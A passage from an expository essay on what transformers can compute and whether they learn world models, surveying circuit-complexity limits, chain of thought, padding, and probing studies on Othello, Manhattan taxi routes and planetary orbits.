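The chain-rule argument describes a perfect predictor, but a transformer that answers in a single forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so it probably can't predict some very simple worlds perfectly, however long it trains. Written reasoning, repeated layers and external memory get around this limit in different ways. Results from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs, show fairly exactly what each one adds.

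### Five cups

Five cups stand in a row in the order ABCDE, and someone keeps swapping two of them. Swapping the first two gives BACDE, and then swapping the second and third gives BCADE. The same two swaps in the opposite order give CABDE. The task is to read a list of $n$ swaps and give the final order of the cups.

This world has only $5! = 120$ states and ten possible swaps, so a complete dynamics model is a table with 1,200 entries. The task is difficult because the list of swaps is long. A network could track the walker on five positions by counting its moves, but counting isn't enough to track the cups because the order of the swaps matters.

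The obvious method takes $n$ steps, one per swap. A team of helpers could finish in fewer rounds by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, so that each pair becomes a single rearrangement, then combining those rearrangements in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly, but a network with a fixed number of layers will have too few layers once $n$ is large enough, unless some shortcut avoids the rounds.

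Whether a shortcut exists is an open question about circuits. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results that compare transformers with circuits built from simple gates. TC0 is the class of problems that such circuits can solve at a fixed depth (the longest chain of gates from input to output). The number of gates may grow with the length of the input, but no faster than some fixed power of that length. Each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or MAJORITY (whether more than half of its inputs are 1) and can take any number of inputs. These circuits are good at counting and averaging.

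A transformer's layer also consists of averages and arithmetic on short numbers, which a few levels of gates can reproduce. A fixed number of layers is therefore equivalent to a circuit of fixed depth, and a single forward pass can solve only problems in TC0. The proof lets the number of digits in each number grow with the logarithm of the input length. If the number of digits is fixed, as on real hardware, the network can solve only the smaller class of problems solvable without MAJORITY gates, which excludes computing whether a long string of bits has an odd number of ones.

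The class NC1 allows gates with at most two inputs, but lets the depth grow in proportion to $\log n$. It includes everything in TC0, and the pairing method shows that it includes the cups as well. In 1986 David Barrington proved that rearranging five objects is as hard as anything in NC1, because a very simple circuit can turn any NC1 problem into a list of rearrangements. A fixed-depth method for the cups would therefore make TC0 and NC1 the same class. Most researchers believe that TC0 is smaller, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is open even whether TC0 equals the far larger class P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a power of the input length. (With four cups a shortcut does exist, because their rearrangements break down into parts that a circuit can handle by counting.)

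So a single pass should fail at some length, but that length may be large. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$ layers are enough to follow any world with finitely many states through $n$ events. By this formula, suitable weights would let 32 layers track 64 swaps, and 80 layers about 262,000. (Their introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which is more than the formula supports.)

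They also trained transformers on a version of the cups problem, using 100 million sequences for each network, and measured the longest list on which accuracy stayed above 95 per cent. According to their fitted curves, a transformer with six layers and 512 numbers per token could track about 23 rearrangements. Doubling the width would raise this to about 30, while quadrupling the depth would raise it to about 310. Depth helps far more than width here, as the theory predicts.

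### Writing down each arrangement

If the network writes the arrangement after every swap, it can produce each new line by finding the last arrangement and the next swap, then looking up the result among the 1,200 entries. No step gets harder as the list grows. Each arrangement it writes becomes input to the bottom layer, so the network no longer has to fit a thousand steps into one pass through its layers.

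Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this on small transformers in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Without written steps, the networks mostly did no better than guessing among five objects, identifying the right one about 20 per cent of the time. Training on written steps also gives a network more correct labels, so they trained another group to predict all the intermediate arrangements in one pass, without reading any of them back. The extra labels weren't enough, and only the networks that could read their earlier steps solved the task well.

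How much a chain of thought adds depends on how its length grows with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove that for $t$ written tokens and an input of length $n$,

$$\mathrm{TIME}(t) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(t^2 + n^2).$$

$\mathrm{TIME}(t)$ contains the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about $t$ steps. $\mathrm{CoT}(t)$ contains those that some transformer can solve with $t$ written tokens. The left side means that one token can do the work of one machine step. The right side limits how much more the tokens can do, and it has a square because every forward pass may consult all the earlier tokens. (The tilde means that the bound ignores logarithmic factors.)

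A chain whose length grows only with $\log n$ adds almost no computational power. For an input of a million tokens, $\log_2 n$ is about 20. If each written token has two possible values, there are about a million possible chains of that length, and a parallel circuit can check them all at once. It tests whether the network would have written each token after the ones before it, then outputs the answer from the only chain that passes. Li, Liu and colleagues used this argument to show that the network stays inside TC0, because the circuit needs only a fixed depth. Merrill and Sabharwal's earlier bound had allowed for slightly more power.

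A chain of thought whose length grows in proportion to $n$ is enough to track the cups and every other world with finitely many states. If its length can grow as any fixed power of $n$, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. This is the strongest theoretical case for long reasoning, although Merrill and Sabharwal point out that running a large model that many times is probably impractical.

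Li, Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for circuits. A transformer can imitate a circuit with $T$ gates by writing $T$ tokens, each giving the output of one gate. The circuit's wiring is stored in the vectors that tell the network each token's position, so the network already contains the program before it starts, and the chain of thought only lets the network carry it out. Their theorem even allows a different network for each input length.

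### Blank tokens and repeated layers

Extra tokens can help a model even when they are meaningless. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a 34-million-parameter transformer to decide whether any three strings of digits in a list sum to zero modulo 10 in every position. The transformer learned to answer perfectly when a row of dots separated the question from the answer, but failed without the dots. Each dot gives the network another vector for storing intermediate results. One dot can hold the sum of the first and second strings, another the sum of the first and third, and the next layer can check whether any other string cancels one of these sums.

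The model processes all the dots in parallel, though, and never feeds a finished result from the top of the network back in at the bottom, as it does with a written arrangement. Blank tokens therefore make the computation wider but not deeper. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, prove that with enough blanks, transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC0. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that similar results hold across different types of attention and widths, as long as the network has enough memory per token to tell positions apart. Blanks are still useful for problems inside TC0. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, report that the open model DeepSeek V3, without special training to use filler tokens, went from 31 to 61 per cent on small systems of equations when these tokens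 preceded its answer.

Repeating layers does add depth. If the network runs the same block of layers about $\log_2 n$ times, each repetition can carry out one round of the pairing method, which solves the cups. The method also works for finding out whether a path connects two nodes of a graph. Let $B_\ell(i,j)$ mean that a path of at most $2^\ell$ edges leads from node $i$ to node $j$. Then

$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j) \iff \text{there is a node } k \text{ with } B_\ell(i,k) \text{ and } B_\ell(k,j).$$

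Ten rounds are enough for a graph with a thousand nodes. For a graph with $n$ nodes, the construction in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* also needs $n^3$ blank tokens, one for every combination of start, midpoint and end nodes.

| What the network gets | What it can solve in principle | The cups at any length? |
|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | only problems in TC0 | no |
| About $\log n$ written tokens | only problems in TC0 | no |
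| Any power of $n$ blank tokens | exactly TC0 | no |
| About $n$ written tokens | every finite-state world, and some problems beyond | yes |
| Any power of $n$ written tokens | exactly P | yes |
| Blank tokens and about $\log n$ repetitions | exactly TC1, where depth may grow with $\log n$ | yes |
| Blank tokens and any power of $\log n$ repetitions | exactly NC, the problems that parallelise well | yes |

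Every "no" in the table depends on the unproved assumption that TC0 is smaller than NC1.

Repeated layers are at least as powerful, step for step, as written tokens. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that they can reproduce any deterministic chain of thought in the same number of iterations. They also allow parallel computation, whereas a chain of thought has to produce its tokens one at a time. However, a long chain can probably solve some problems that a small number of repetitions can't, because most researchers think that some problems in P don't parallelise well.

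### Unlimited memory

If its chain of thought can grow without limit, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine. A Turing machine has a finite table of rules and an endless tape that a head reads and writes one square at a time. In the constructions that Kolaitis and Sengupta describe, the chain of thought replaces the tape. Each token records what the machine wrote and which way the head moved. To read the current square, the transformer adds up the moves to find the head's position, finds the last time the head was there, and copies what the machine wrote then.

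These proofs use weights chosen for the purpose. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023), Dale Schuurmans asked whether an existing model would work. A model that gives a fixed reply to each input and reads only inputs of limited length has finitely many possible states, so it can't run every algorithm on its own. Schuurmans connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM, with its weights unchanged, to an external store of named strings. A small program fetches the next prompt from the store, fills in stored values, and passes it to the model. It then saves the assignments in the model's reply to the store and repeats the cycle. With a suitable set of prompts, the whole system simulates a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols, which can run any program given to it on its tape. Because the machine's rule table is finite, Schuurmans could check the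 model's replies case by case.

In this system, the program supplies the unlimited memory and repeats the cycle, while the model applies the rules. Schuurmans deliberately kept the program's text processing simple so that the program wouldn't do the computing itself. But the model also has little to do, because fifteen states and two symbols give at most thirty rules. A thirty-line table could replace the model, and the system would still be universal. The result shows that a language model can serve as the processor of a general-purpose computer, but not that the model knows much about any world.

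Schuurmans, Hanjun Dai and Francesco Zanini removed the external store in 2024, in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. The model reads a window that moves along a long text, and each new token goes to the end of that text, which therefore works as a queue. Whatever the model writes comes back into view later. They proved that 2,027 rules for such a queue are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine, and they found a single prompt with which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every rule correctly. Software still has to move the window and store the text, which must be able to grow without limit. Here too, the researchers supplied the rules.

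Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, use a similar division of labour for mathematics problems. Their software stops a model after about every 8,000 tokens, deletes most of what it has written, and restarts it with the question and the last few thousand tokens. Reinforcement learning trains the model to put whatever it will need later into the tokens that the software keeps, which serve the same function as the internal state of a recurrent network. A model with 1.5 billion weights reasoning this way for up to 24,000 tokens did at least as well as one that could reread its whole chain.

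### A solution that exists may not be one that training finds

The positive theorems show that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) say explicitly that their positive results don't imply that a transformer can learn to use intermediate steps effectively. Negative results are safer to apply, since a network can't learn to do something that no setting of its weights allows.

Pfau and colleagues found this gap in their experiments. Their networks learned to use the dots only when the training data also contained worked solutions whose steps could all run in parallel, as the computation over the dots must. The networks did not learn to use the dots from worked solutions closer to human reasoning, where later steps depend on earlier results.

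Written steps can fail in a similar way. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to track a coin through a series of flips, writing down the result of each. It made no mistakes on lists as long as those it had trained on. But after training on up to 10 flips, it got 12 per cent right on lists of 10 to 100, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. After training on up to 40 flips, it got 64 per cent right on lists of 40 to 100. In theory, there is a method that works at any length, but this network evidently hadn't learned it.

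Their own design reached 98 per cent after training on no more than 10 flips. It writes short thoughts while it reads the input and compresses each one into a fixed-size state that it adds to the tokens that follow. This may help because each flip arrives when the network needs it. A network that writes its steps after reading the input has to find its place in the list again at every step, and a rule for doing that on short lists may not work on long ones. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the new design also learned from data that showed where in the input each step belonged. On a harder task with several interacting variables, it reached only 34 per cent after the shortest training, compared with 7 per cent for written steps.

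### New computation and new information

Without tools, a model reasons using only its weights, its context and perhaps some random numbers for picking tokens. None of these changes while it reasons, except that the model adds its own text to the context. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that this text can't contain more information about the world than its sources did. Yet writing down the arrangements of the cups clearly helps.

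Yilun Xu and co-workers resolved this tension in 2020 in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They measure information relative to what an observer can compute. Let $V$ be the set of prediction rules that the observer can carry out, let $X$ be what it sees, and let $Y$ be what it wants to know. Its remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any of its rules achieves,

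$$H_V(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f(Y \mid X)\big],$$

and the usable information in $X$ is $I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid X)$, where $H_V(Y)$ is the same quantity for an observer that sees nothing.

Suppose a ball starts under cup A in a row of five cups, $X$ is a long random list of swaps, and $Y$ is the ball's final place in the row. All five places are about equally likely, so the uncertainty about $Y$ is $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits. An observer with unlimited computing power can work through the list and get all 2.32 bits. If a fixed-depth network can do no better than guess, it gets zero bits of usable information from the same list. If we add the arrangement after each swap to the input, the network only has to read the last one, and its usable information rises to 2.32 bits. Computation can therefore increase the information that a limited observer can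 use, even when it adds no new information about $Y$.

Marc Finzi and co-workers took this further in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026). They divide data into the structure that an observer with limited computing time can learn and the part that looks random to that observer. They too argue that computation can create useful information. Mathematics is the clearest example, since the axioms determine the theorems but people still have to derive them. Sutton's exception for mathematics is consistent with this.

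With longer reasoning, a model can work out the present state of a world from its history, if it already has the rules. It can also simulate what an action would lead to, and search for a rule that fits the examples in the context. That search might turn scattered observations into something closer to a rule-level model. But if two rules fit all the examples equally well, more reasoning can at most show the model that both fit. Its choice between them must then depend on the biases already in its weights.

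The log of the two lamps contains no information about which lamp drives the other, so no chain of thought can work it out from the log, even with unlimited computing power. A system that could switch lamp A on and off would get new observations. Access to the lamp helps here, and a longer run matters because it gives the system time to use that access.

External memory can therefore serve two purposes. In Schuurmans's system it is a workspace for intermediate results, like a chain of thought. But it can also keep observations that are no longer in the context. Suppose that on Monday a system switched lamp A on by hand twenty times and noted that lamp B was on eighteen of those times. On Tuesday its context contains only the ordinary log and this note. The note almost settles which lamp drives the other, because B would have been on only about ten times if B drove A. Learned memory could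 serve the same purpose if the system updated its weights on Monday's trials.

A file of notes can mix results of new trials with conclusions drawn from existing data, without marking which is which. If the system had spent Monday only reasoning about the log, it might have written "A seems to drive B". On Tuesday that note would look as useful as the record of twenty trials, but it would add no information to the log.

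## Networks trained from scratch in small artificial worlds

Training may never find the weights that solve a problem, even if they exist, so researchers have to train a network and examine it to learn what training produces. This is difficult with ordinary text because nobody has a record of the true state of the world after each word. Researchers can get such a record by writing a program that generates games, walks or planetary orbits. They turn each run into a sequence of tokens and train a new network only on those sequences. They can then compare the network's activations and outputs with the true state at any point. They also know that the network didn't learn the rules from a book about the game, as ChatGPT might have.

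### Othello

*Emergent World Representations* (Kenneth Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) uses the board game Othello, which has simpler rules than chess but far too many possible games to memorise. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and every trapped disc changes colour. Each token gives only the square of the new disc, so finding the legal moves requires working out all the colour changes so far.

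Their main network had eight layers and represented each token with 512 numbers. It learned from games in which a program picked every move at random from the legal ones, so there was no strategy to imitate. The training data didn't include the rules or a picture of the board, but the network learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy.

They then trained probes to read from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe did poorly, but one that was a small neural network did well. The second probe may have worked out the board itself, so they also changed the activations to correspond to a different board. The network's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the new board. The network therefore uses something that corresponds to the board, even if the probe did some of the computation.

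Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why the linear probe had failed. Let $m$ be $+1$ for a disc that belongs to the player about to move ("mine") and $-1$ for one that belongs to the opponent ("theirs"). Let $p$ be $+1$ when black is about to move and $-1$ when white is. The disc's colour, with $+1$ for black, is then the product

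$$c = p\,m.$$

No linear function $am + bp + d$ equals this product. The disc is black when $m$ and $p$ are both $1$ and when both are $-1$, so the function must give $1$ in both cases, and adding the two equations gives $2d = 2$. The disc is white in the other two cases, and adding those equations gives $2d = -2$, a contradiction. So a network can store the whole board as the value of $m$ for every square, while a linear probe for colour fails.

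Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg instead trained a linear probe to label each square "mine", "theirs" or "empty", and it could read the board. They could also change the network's representation of the board by adding vectors to the activations. These labels suit a network that predicts legal moves, because the rules are the same for both players and the network can use one set of calculations for both. The result also shows that a failed probe is only weak evidence that a representation is missing, since the network had represented the board all along in a form that the first experimenters had not tried.

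The finding that networks trained on Othello represent the state of the board is among the best established in this field. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) repeated the linear interventions and reports near-perfect control, with the network proposing only moves that were legal on the edited board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' features to the board without labelled examples, with up to 99 per cent accuracy, and found that the models had learned similar features.

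*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) reports that the network works out the state of the board using many independent decision rules, each concerned with a small part of it. For example, if a player has just moved to A4, the opponent holds B4 and the player holds C4, one rule might flip B4 to the player. The network seems to have a separate rule for each place on the board, whereas a person needs only one for all lines of discs. The researchers' best guess is that the network has only these heuristics, though they could not rule out that it also contains a compact general procedure. One reader replied that such a collection may be close to the best this architecture can do, since applying a few general rules repeatedly isn't obviously more efficient for a transformer than keeping a copy for every square.

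Other artificial worlds gave similar results. In 2024 Karvonen trained a network on chess games and found representations of the board and of hidden variables such as the players' skill. Skill helps predict moves because strong and weak players choose different ones. In 2023 Jin and Rinard trained a network on short programs and used probes to read the state a program would be in as it ran. This challenges Bender and Koller's claim that a model which reads only source code can't learn what programs do, but it doesn't clearly refute it, because the training text also included examples of the programs' inputs and outputs.

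### Taxi routes in Manhattan

A network may predict legal moves and pass a probe test even when its outputs are not consistent with any coherent world. Predicting legal moves is weak evidence of a world model on its own, as the example of a walker on a line of a thousand positions showed.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, therefore built tests on whole continuations. If two routes end at the same junction and have the same destination, the same sets of directions are possible after both. If the routes end at different junctions, at least one set of directions is possible after only one of them.

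The artificial world is a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets, and the journeys' endpoints come from real taxi rides. Each training sequence gives a start, a destination, and a list of compass directions between them. Separate transformers were trained on shortest paths, shortest paths disturbed by imaginary traffic, and random walks. On new journeys, 96 to 99 per cent of the networks' routes were valid, and 97 per cent of the routes from the shortest-path network were the shortest possible.

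To test whether the network recognised that two routes led to the same place, the researchers sampled 30 continuations from it after the first route. The pair failed if any step in any continuation had a probability below 1 per cent after the second route. For routes to different places, they measured how many of the continuations that truly distinguish the two places also did so in the network's predictions. Separately, they forced detours by replacing the network's chosen direction with another legal one at random steps.

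| Training routes | Junction read by a linear probe | Same state treated alike | Different states told apart | Valid routes with 0 / 1 / 10 / 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.99 / 0.69 / 0.08 / 0.00 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.96 / 0.52 / 0.03 / 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 / 0.97 |

When each step had a 1 per cent chance of a detour, the shortest-path network failed on nearly a third of routes. Its training routes average about 40 tokens, so only about a third of routes contain a detour at that rate. A single detour therefore seems to have caused failure on almost every route where it occurred, even though a probe could read the junction more than 90 per cent of the time.

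Vafa, Chen and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Their algorithm kept the real junctions and used real streets wherever it could. It added a made-up street only when a route made no sense otherwise, choosing the one that explained the most further steps. On the resulting map, some streets labelled north-west ran east, and others would need flyovers. As a control, they took routes from the true map, added errors at the network's error rate, and ran the same algorithm. The control map looked much more like Manhattan, so the network's errors are not just random.

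The score of 0.50 for random walks is less damning, because the test is strict. If disagreements were spread evenly, a network would get this score when 98 per cent of single continuations agreed, since $0.977^{30} \approx 0.5$. The score also depends on the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 1 per cent to one in a million raises the score to 0.99, but reduces the score for telling states apart to 0.11. The network also copes with a detour at half of all steps, which suggests it has learned a good deal about the streets.

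A stronger objection concerns the other two networks. Many turns that are legal in Manhattan never appear on a shortest path, so a perfect predictor of shortest paths would give them no probability. The tests therefore measure knowledge that the training data barely contained. Vafa, Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello when they tested two of the networks that Kenneth Li's team had trained. The one that learned from random games scored 0.98 for treating identical boards alike and 1.00 for telling different boards apart, and detours hardly affected it. The one that learned from championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27 on the same measures, and only 5 per cent of its games stayed legal with detours at a tenth of the moves. Good players leave most legal moves unplayed, so a network trained only on their games learns little about the rest of the game.

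### Learning a new task from a few examples

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues moved from testing networks on detours to testing them on new tasks. Their method, the *inductive bias probe*, starts with a network that has learned to predict a world. They fine-tune it (continue its training) on a few examples of a new quantity that depends only on the state, then look at what it predicts for other cases. A network whose inductive bias follows the state should give the same answer for any two histories that lead to the same state, whatever the new quantity is.

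For the five-position walker and for Othello, they gave each state a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled histories, and recorded its answers for others. They did this for 100 different datasets $D$. Write $\varphi(x)$ for the true state after history $x$ and $\hat{m}_D(x)$ for the answer of the network fine-tuned on $D$. The two scores are

$$R = P\big(\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \varphi(x) = \varphi(x')\big),$$

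$$S = 1 - P\big(\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \varphi(x) \neq \varphi(x')\big).$$

$R$ measures whether the network respects states and $S$ whether it distinguishes them. A network that answers 1 to everything gets a perfect $R$ and no credit for $S$. They rescaled both scores so that 0 means uninformative and 1 means perfect. In the table, the first number in each cell is for a network that started from random weights and got only the fine-tuning, and the second is for one that had first learned to predict the next token. (LSTM, Mamba and Mamba-2 are all designs that, like the plain recurrent network, carry a fixed-size internal state.)

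| Network | Walker, $R$ | Walker, $S$ | Othello, $R$ | Othello, $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

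Learning to predict moves helped every network respect the walker's states, though the transformer came last on both scores. The Othello result is more surprising, because the transformer's top prediction was legal 99.9 per cent of the time, yet on this test it respected boards no better than a network with random weights and distinguished them worse. This is partly because the networks merge boards that have the same legal moves, as they merge the walker's middle positions. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the board, its board often had some wrong squares but exactly the right legal moves.

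The same paper also contains contrary evidence. The networks were also trained to predict three meaningful properties of the board, such as which colour has more discs. On disc majority, the transformer reached 96 per cent accuracy after learning Othello and 75 per cent from random weights, so its earlier training clearly helped. The paper reports that the inductive bias scores correlate with success on these tasks, but the individual results don't follow this pattern closely. Of the five trained networks, the plain recurrent one distinguished boards best but did worst on all three properties. The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning. With 500 examples instead of 100, the transformer's $S$ on Othello rises to 0.85 and its $R$ falls to 0.58. Random labels on short openings may be too artificial a task to show how useful a board representation is.

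The transformers trained on walks across a two-dimensional grid, which kept track of position even when the next move didn't require it, suggest where reusable knowledge might sit. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* compares networks trained on different versions of the walk, with one endpoint, two endpoints or obstacles. After the first attention layer, the well-trained networks had arranged the states almost identically, with a similarity of 0.95 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Three numbers, two for the average displacement and one for time, were enough to reconstruct most of the activations. The next layer adapted this common map to each task, and the similarity dropped sharply. If Othello networks work the same way, the board may be easy to read in the middle layers, while the later layers, from which a new task has to start, are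 already specialised for legal moves. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the grid networks saw only eight moves at a time and never faced a new situation.

### Orbits without gravity

In the best-known experiment in their paper, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals, rounding each coordinate to one of 7,000 bins. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 20 billion tokens of this data to predict the next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect), and its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planets stay where they are.

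Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. A network that had found this law while learning orbits should need very few examples to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on the orbits of our own solar system with 1 per cent of the true forces, and its other force predictions were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems and used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind its predictions. They ran the search on five samples and got five different laws, all of them nonsense. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance at all.

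Nobody can work out the force on a light planet from its path alone, because its mass has almost no effect on the path. Vafa and colleagues made the task fairer by giving the network two true force values from each test system, after which only the distance matters. When a simple method made predictions by comparing each case with the two most similar training cases, using the true masses and distances, the same search recovered Newton's law from those predictions every time. Vafa and colleagues also trained a second transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, but the search then returned $F \propto m_1/e^r$, which is still wrong.

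All five false laws came from one fine-tuned network, and each was fitted to a sample of 1,000 of the network's predictions. When predictions follow no simple law, a formula search will return a different odd formula for each sample. So the experiment shows that the network's answers don't follow Newton's law, but it provides little evidence about whether the network contains five laws of its own.

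One could object that this network had not been trained on physics texts. In an appendix, Vafa and colleagues gave a similar task to three general reasoning models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, each model received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, with the true force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. The prompt described the numbers only as "outcomes" and allowed reasoning of any length.

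The arithmetic is easy for anyone who suspects gravity. In the printed example, the planet is at $(-26.06, -7.01)$ when the outcome is $2.908 \times 10^{-5}$. The squared distance from the sun is 728.3, and multiplying the two gives 0.0212. A second known value gives the same product. The last position, $(-20.28, -15.66)$, has a squared distance of 656.5, so its outcome should be about $0.0212/656.5 = 3.23 \times 10^{-5}$. Most of the models' answers were nevertheless poor, and the formula search again failed to find Newton's law, though the false laws were simpler than before. All three models could surely have stated the law if asked, but they failed to recognise that it applied. However, five solar systems are a small sample, and working out hundreds of values by hand in text tests the ability to sustain a long calculation as well as knowledge of physics.

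### From Kepler to Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the transformer failed for reasons that are easy to fix. They propose three constraints and show the effect of each.

The first is *spatial smoothness*. Rounding coordinates to 7,000 bins gives each bin its own random vector at the start of training, so the network has to learn from data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. It learned this only roughly. In the published weights, a linear probe recovered a bin's place with an $R^2$ of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network that can't measure distances accurately has little hope of finding a law that depends on $1/r^2$. In a simpler world of one-dimensional waves, with $D$ training tokens and $V$ bins, the error of the learned map followed

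$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33},$$

so doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Fewer bins help, and so does feeding in the coordinates as plain numbers.

The second constraint, *stability*, addresses a problem with predicting positions as plain numbers. When the network continues an orbit from its own predictions, small errors grow until the planet falls into the sun or flies off. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, predicting plain numbers worked better than predicting bins for every amount of data they tried.

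These two changes were still not enough to produce a Newtonian model. The network now represented the ellipse, the shape Kepler had found in planetary orbits. A linear probe could read the ellipse's dimensions with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, and the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.9. Liu and colleagues then imposed a third constraint, *temporal locality*, by cutting the context from 100 positions to two. The $R^2$ rose to 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

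Newton's mechanics explains why two positions are the right number. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is roughly

$$\vec{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\vec{r}_t - \vec{r}_{t-1} + (\Delta t)^2\,\vec{a}(\vec{r}_t), \qquad \vec{a}(\vec{r}) = -GM\,\frac{\vec{r}}{|\vec{r}|^3}.$$

The first two terms carry the planet forward in a straight line, and the last one adds the pull of a sun of mass $M$. A network given only two positions can't fit an ellipse, so it has to compute the pull.

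The same equation weakens the evidence because it can be rearranged to give the pull as a linear combination of two inputs and the correct output. A linear probe could therefore assemble the pull from those inputs and an accurate prediction, even if the network never computed it as a separate quantity. The probe also recovered the strength of the pull, which is better evidence because it isn't a linear combination of this kind. Liu and colleagues report no interventions on these representations, and they don't repeat the test that the earlier network failed, in which it had to learn about forces from a few examples.

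A longer context led the network away from learning forces, much as Mitchell's guess about the limits of human memory would suggest. But it also made the predicted orbits more accurate, because an ellipse fitted to 100 positions is less sensitive to noise, so whether the extra memory helped depends on what the network is for. A context of two positions would not have worked in the original experiment, where the sun's mass varied from system to system, because two positions can't reveal that mass. Liu and colleagues used the same sun for every orbit and knew from the equation how much history to keep, which someone looking for an unknown law wouldn't know in advance. Their result also concerns the context during training, and a network that has already learned the law may have no trouble with a longer record.

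### Hiding the intermediate states

Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, changed the training task but kept the data and the network the same. One of their worlds has 1,024 states in random order and two actions, left and right, which always undo each other. If left leads from state 2 to state 1, then right must lead from 1 to 2. They held 5 per cent of the transitions out of the training data, choosing only ones that could be inferred from a reverse transition that remained in it.

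In ordinary training, the network read a start state, an action, the resulting state and another action, and predicted each state from everything before it. It learned every transition in the data but got only 0.4 per cent of the transitions missing from the data right, which is no better than guessing. Larger networks, larger worlds and longer training made no difference. Detkov and Thomson then used the same paths but hid the intermediate state from the input, so the network had to predict the result of two actions from the start state alone. This network got at least 93 per cent of the missing transitions right, and 96 per cent on average across four architectures and three kinds of rules.

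The likely reason, which also explains why networks fail on star graphs, is that each prediction is a separate lookup when the input contains the correct intermediate state. Writing out each arrangement of the five cups lets a network apply a table of transitions that it knows completely, but doesn't help it fill in missing transitions. Training on written steps may even remove the need to learn the rule that would supply them.

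Hiding states didn't always work. No network learned that repeating an action three, four or five times leads back to the start. Accuracy also fell quickly when an answer depended on other missing answers. In a world where the order of two actions doesn't matter, accuracy was 95 per cent for transitions that follow directly from the data, 49 per cent for those that need one more step of inference and 15 per cent for those that need two more. Training on paths of four actions instead of two raised accuracy on the transitions that need one more step from 49 to 95 per cent.

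### From small networks to large ones

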